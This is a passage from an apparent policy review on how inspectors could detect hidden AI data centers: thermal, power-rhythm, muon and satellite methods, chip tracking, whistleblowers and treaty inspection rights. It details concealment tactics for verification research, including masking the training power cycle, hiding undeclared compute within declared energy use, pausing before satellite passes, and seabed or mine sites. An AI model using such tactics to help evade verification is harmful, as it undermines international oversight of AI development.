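| Extra muons | 29% more through the hall | A separate patch for each hall | Inspectors with a tunnel or borehole below the halls | Only by suggesting a layout |
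| Gases and particles | None, unless it burns fuel | None, unless it burns fuel | Crews with samplers downwind | No |
| Rhythm of the power draw | About one cycle a second during training | The same | Inspectors with a fast meter on the supply | Often, but some other machines have similar rhythms |

Power and heat together are more informative than either alone. A pumping station uses most of its electricity to move water, so a site that takes in 10 MW and releases nearly 10 MW of heat is probably something else. A mine's consumption usually follows its shifts and ore output, and a bunker on standby uses little power. Few other kinds of site resemble a data center, and cryptocurrency mines are the hardest to distinguish because they also run racks of electronics day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 MW.

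The biggest difference from a nuclear or chemical weapons site is that computing produces no chemical trace comparable to the xenon from a nuclear test or the solvent from plutonium separation. Spectroscopy and chemical sensing, two of the five methods that Happer and colleagues rated as promising, would therefore have almost nothing to detect at a data center on mains power.

Generating power on site would bring back some of the evidence. Scher and Thiergart point out that American naval reactors produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity, so a state could power a secret site with a similar reactor. But a reactor that makes 100 MW of electricity typically gives off another 200 MW as heat, which would triple the heat the operator has to hide.

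A data center could also pause briefly when a satellite is due. AI developers regularly save a training run's progress so that they can restart after a fault. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's figures for Llama 3, whose training on 16,384 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. A few deliberate pauses a day might add little to the time already lost. They would add much more if thermal satellites passed 20 times a day, as SatVu hopes, and each pause would have to start early enough for warm pipes and coolers to cool down before the pass.

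### Evidence that the machines are computers

During AI training, thousands of chips calculate together for a fraction of a second, then draw less power while they exchange results. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tried to detect this cycle with a single meter on a facility's electricity supply. They modelled the cycle as repeating 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, with power dropping by about 30% during each exchange.

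The frequency drifts because each cycle has to wait for the slowest chip, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues instead used an algorithm from sonar and gravitational-wave research that finds the most likely path of a drifting tone. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so an electricity company's half-hourly readings would be useless.

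They then tried eight ways to hide the cycle. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle helped much, and the best version hid training in 73% of five-minute windows. Over a full day, the detector still caught 87% of runs disguised this way, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. In a small real training experiment, this disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result.

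The figures are encouraging, but the power data were simulated. The study also compared training with a model of inference, the work of answering users' requests, at a data center that inspectors already knew about. At a suspicious mine, inspectors would have to rule out piston pumps and grinding mills, which can also have slow rhythms. And a hidden data center might do only inference, which in the model lacks training's steady cycle.

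Another problem is that batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth out the cycle without slowing the training, and data centers may install them anyway to protect the grid. Kimpson and colleagues suggest moving the meter to the chips' side of the batteries, but at a secret underground site that probably requires getting inside.

In principle, the cycle should also appear in the magnetic field around the supply cable. The field of the reference site's buried cable is 210 picotesla at 100 m, and the cycle would make it fluctuate by on the order of 20 picotesla, far above natural magnetic noise. The changing loads of other customers could still hide this fluctuation, and Kimpson and colleagues tested only a power meter, so the estimate still needs an experimental test.

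Measurements taken close to a chip can reveal what kind of work it is doing. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Kimpson et al., 2026), which used measurements from an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, reports that a current probe around the chip's power cables can separate training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. This would help inspectors check what a declared data center is doing, but it wouldn't help them find a hidden one, because they would already have to be at the chip to attach the probe.

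Power readings are much weaker evidence of how much computing took place. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggested that inspectors could reasonably estimate a data center's computation from its energy use. But the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values and the chip's voltage, so an operator can cheat by running the declared work with less energy and using the energy saved for secret work.

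Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the size of this loophole on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a perfect power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because secret work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule designed to cheat hid work equal to at least 0.41 times capacity. Inspectors with much greater access, such as the right to rerun the declared work under the same conditions, could reduce the limit to 0.059. An undeclared site would have no declared work to rerun, so the power reading would mainly indicate how many chips the site could hold.

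### How much the size matters

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably pick out ordinary data centers above about 10 MW and may fail below that. The main clue is the cooling equipment:

- At 10 MW, a data center usually has cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual on a small building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones.
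- At 1 MW, it can use air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel.
- At 100 kW, it fits in a 12 m shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW limit rests on one test. In that test, a classifier built by Joshua Clymer recognised every data center in the sample above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten report no false-alarm rate, which matters at least as much as the detection rate in a search of a whole country.

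The Federation of American Scientists is more doubtful. In a study focused on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, it still concludes that searching for unknown ones with ordinary satellite pictures may not be feasible, because the buildings can look too generic. It recommends using satellite pictures to follow construction at known sites. The two positions are compatible, because recognising a data center in a picture is easier than picking one out from every warehouse and factory in a country.

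Putting the machines underground hides the building, but the coolers still have to sit at the surface. A bank of cooling towers next to a tunnel entrance, with no factory nearby to explain them, would be a very good clue.

Power records also become less useful as data centers get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW. Smelters, chemical plants and other steady users of power lengthen the list of candidates, but investigators could still work through it country by country. At 100 kW, the candidates include millions of ordinary commercial customers.

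All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the data center. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out secret sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They give no probability for either size and say that active concealment needs more study.

### Underground, under water or in plain sight

In September 2026, Teague and colleagues asked whether a country could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. They found power and cooling were manageable but maintenance was not. Technicians often have to unplug, clean or replace optical connections by hand, and with today's designs they would have to raise a sealed capsule to reach the connections inside. At the failure rate of Meta's training run, a cluster of 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour.

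Building on the seabed is also conspicuous. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cables such a site needs. Most of these ships broadcast their positions. The capsules would have to come from shipyards that can make pressure hulls, and satellites can watch those shipyards.

Teague and colleagues consider an underground site the more practical hiding place because it would be easier to maintain and to disguise as a mine, and could generate its own power. They think hiding the data center in an ordinary industrial building would be easier still, because deliveries and staff would attract no notice.

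The comparison is convincing on maintenance and construction but less complete on detection, because Teague and colleagues calculated heat and sound levels only for the seabed. They suggest that land sites may be easier to find once running. The heat figures support this for a 100 MW site with coolers on the surface, but not for a 10 MW site that drains into a big river.

The third option is also a problem for geophysics in general. If a warehouse is the easiest place to hide AI chips, a government that searches only for tunnels may be looking in the wrong place. Going underground makes the most sense for an owner who also fears bombing or already has a suitable mine.

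### Where the first clue could come from

Chip records are the most promising source, because only a handful of companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million. Those could still fill a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is, and Epoch AI had identified the facilities for only 15% of the total.

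If chips were missing, investigators would know to look for a hidden data center and roughly how large it is, but not where it is. Deliveries are unlikely to help much in locating it, because 10,000 H100s in eight-chip servers weigh about 160 tonnes, or eight truckloads, compared with 7,800 truckloads of rock excavated from the hall.

Other purchases may narrow the search. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes monitoring sales of the equipment needed to build and run a data center, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* adds customs records as another source. For example, a mine that buys ten megawatts of chillers and transformers after its ore has run out would merit further investigation. Electricity records could then show whether the mine is using the equipment.

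People can reveal both what a hidden facility is for and where it is. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, puts whistleblowers first among eight ways to uncover secret projects. The paper suggests asylum for whistleblowers' families and rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. It also proposes interviews with researchers and sting operations against people willing to sell chips or join a secret project. A data center that needs repairs several times a day needs technicians, each of whom is a possible source.

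*Verifying International Agreements on AI* judges that inspections would struggle to find well-hidden data centers. It argues that whistleblower programmes and records of who has held each chip could still work, even if a country spread its computing over many small sites.

Geophysics would come in after these clues. If an informer named a mining district and power records narrowed the search to three mines, a team could check each one for warm outlets on winter nights, follow the supply cables and listen for pumps. If these checks pointed to the same mine, that would be a reasonable basis for demanding entry, but it would not prove that there were AI chips inside.

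### What an agreement would have to allow

Each kind of measurement needs a different permission:

- **Satellite images** need none, but the agreement could forbid interference. Scher notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START protect each side's own monitoring in this way.
- **Aerial surveys** need the right to fly low over the suspected area, with magnetic and thermal sensors, at times the owner does not choose.
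- **Power records** need the electricity company's cooperation and some way to check private generators.
- **Geophones, gravimeters and seismic crews** need access to the land above the site, in some cases for weeks.
- **Muon detectors** need a tunnel or boreholes below the hall, possibly for months.
- **Fast power meters** need a secure place on the supply cable, and perhaps another beyond any batteries.

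The agreement would also have to let inspectors ask what the machines are for, which the nuclear test ban treaty does not allow. Scher suggests following the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows short-notice inspections anywhere in a member state and does not let that state refuse. No state has ever requested such an inspection, so it is hard to know how well one would work against a government that is hiding something.

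Sending inspectors inside would settle the question faster than any survey, since racks of AI servers are easy to recognise, but it may be politically difficult. Scher and Thiergart point out that many data centers run sensitive government networks, and a military bunker would be at least as sensitive. A country might accept geophones on the hillside more readily than inspectors in its command post.

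Geophysics may be more useful at sites a country has already declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* warns that an owner could keep undeclared chips in secret rooms there, or move them during an inspection. Inspectors would have permission to be on site and would be searching only one building and its grounds. Radar or resistivity surveys might well detect a room a few metres behind a basement wall, which is much easier than detecting a hall under 100 m of rock.

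### Could a large site stay hidden?

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) argues that nobody can hide a data center large enough to train the most advanced models, because its power consumption and physical footprint are too big. This is persuasive for a 100 MW site that buys its power from the grid and uses cooling towers, but it is too strong as a general rule because the paper did not examine sites inside mines or sites that discharge their heat into a river.

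Scher and Thiergart doubt that governments can rely on finding secret data centers, and advise them to track chips instead. Their example is a site with 5,000 H100s, which draws about 6 MW, similar to 5,500 American homes. They expect that a state with the chips could hide such a site, and could link 20 such sites over a network to match one site with 100,000 H100s. Rahman accepts that spreading computing over small enough sites would defeat thermal and electrical detection, and recommends chip tracking, whistleblowing and financial investigations.

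Splitting a project across several sites also gives searchers more chances to find one. Suppose a builder replaces one 100 MW site with ten 10 MW sites, each with a 20% chance of discovery. If those chances are independent, searchers have an 89% chance of finding at least one. One discovery would prove that the country had broken the agreement, and might lead investigators to the suppliers and staff of the other sites. Those sites, with 90% of the computing, could keep running until investigators found them.
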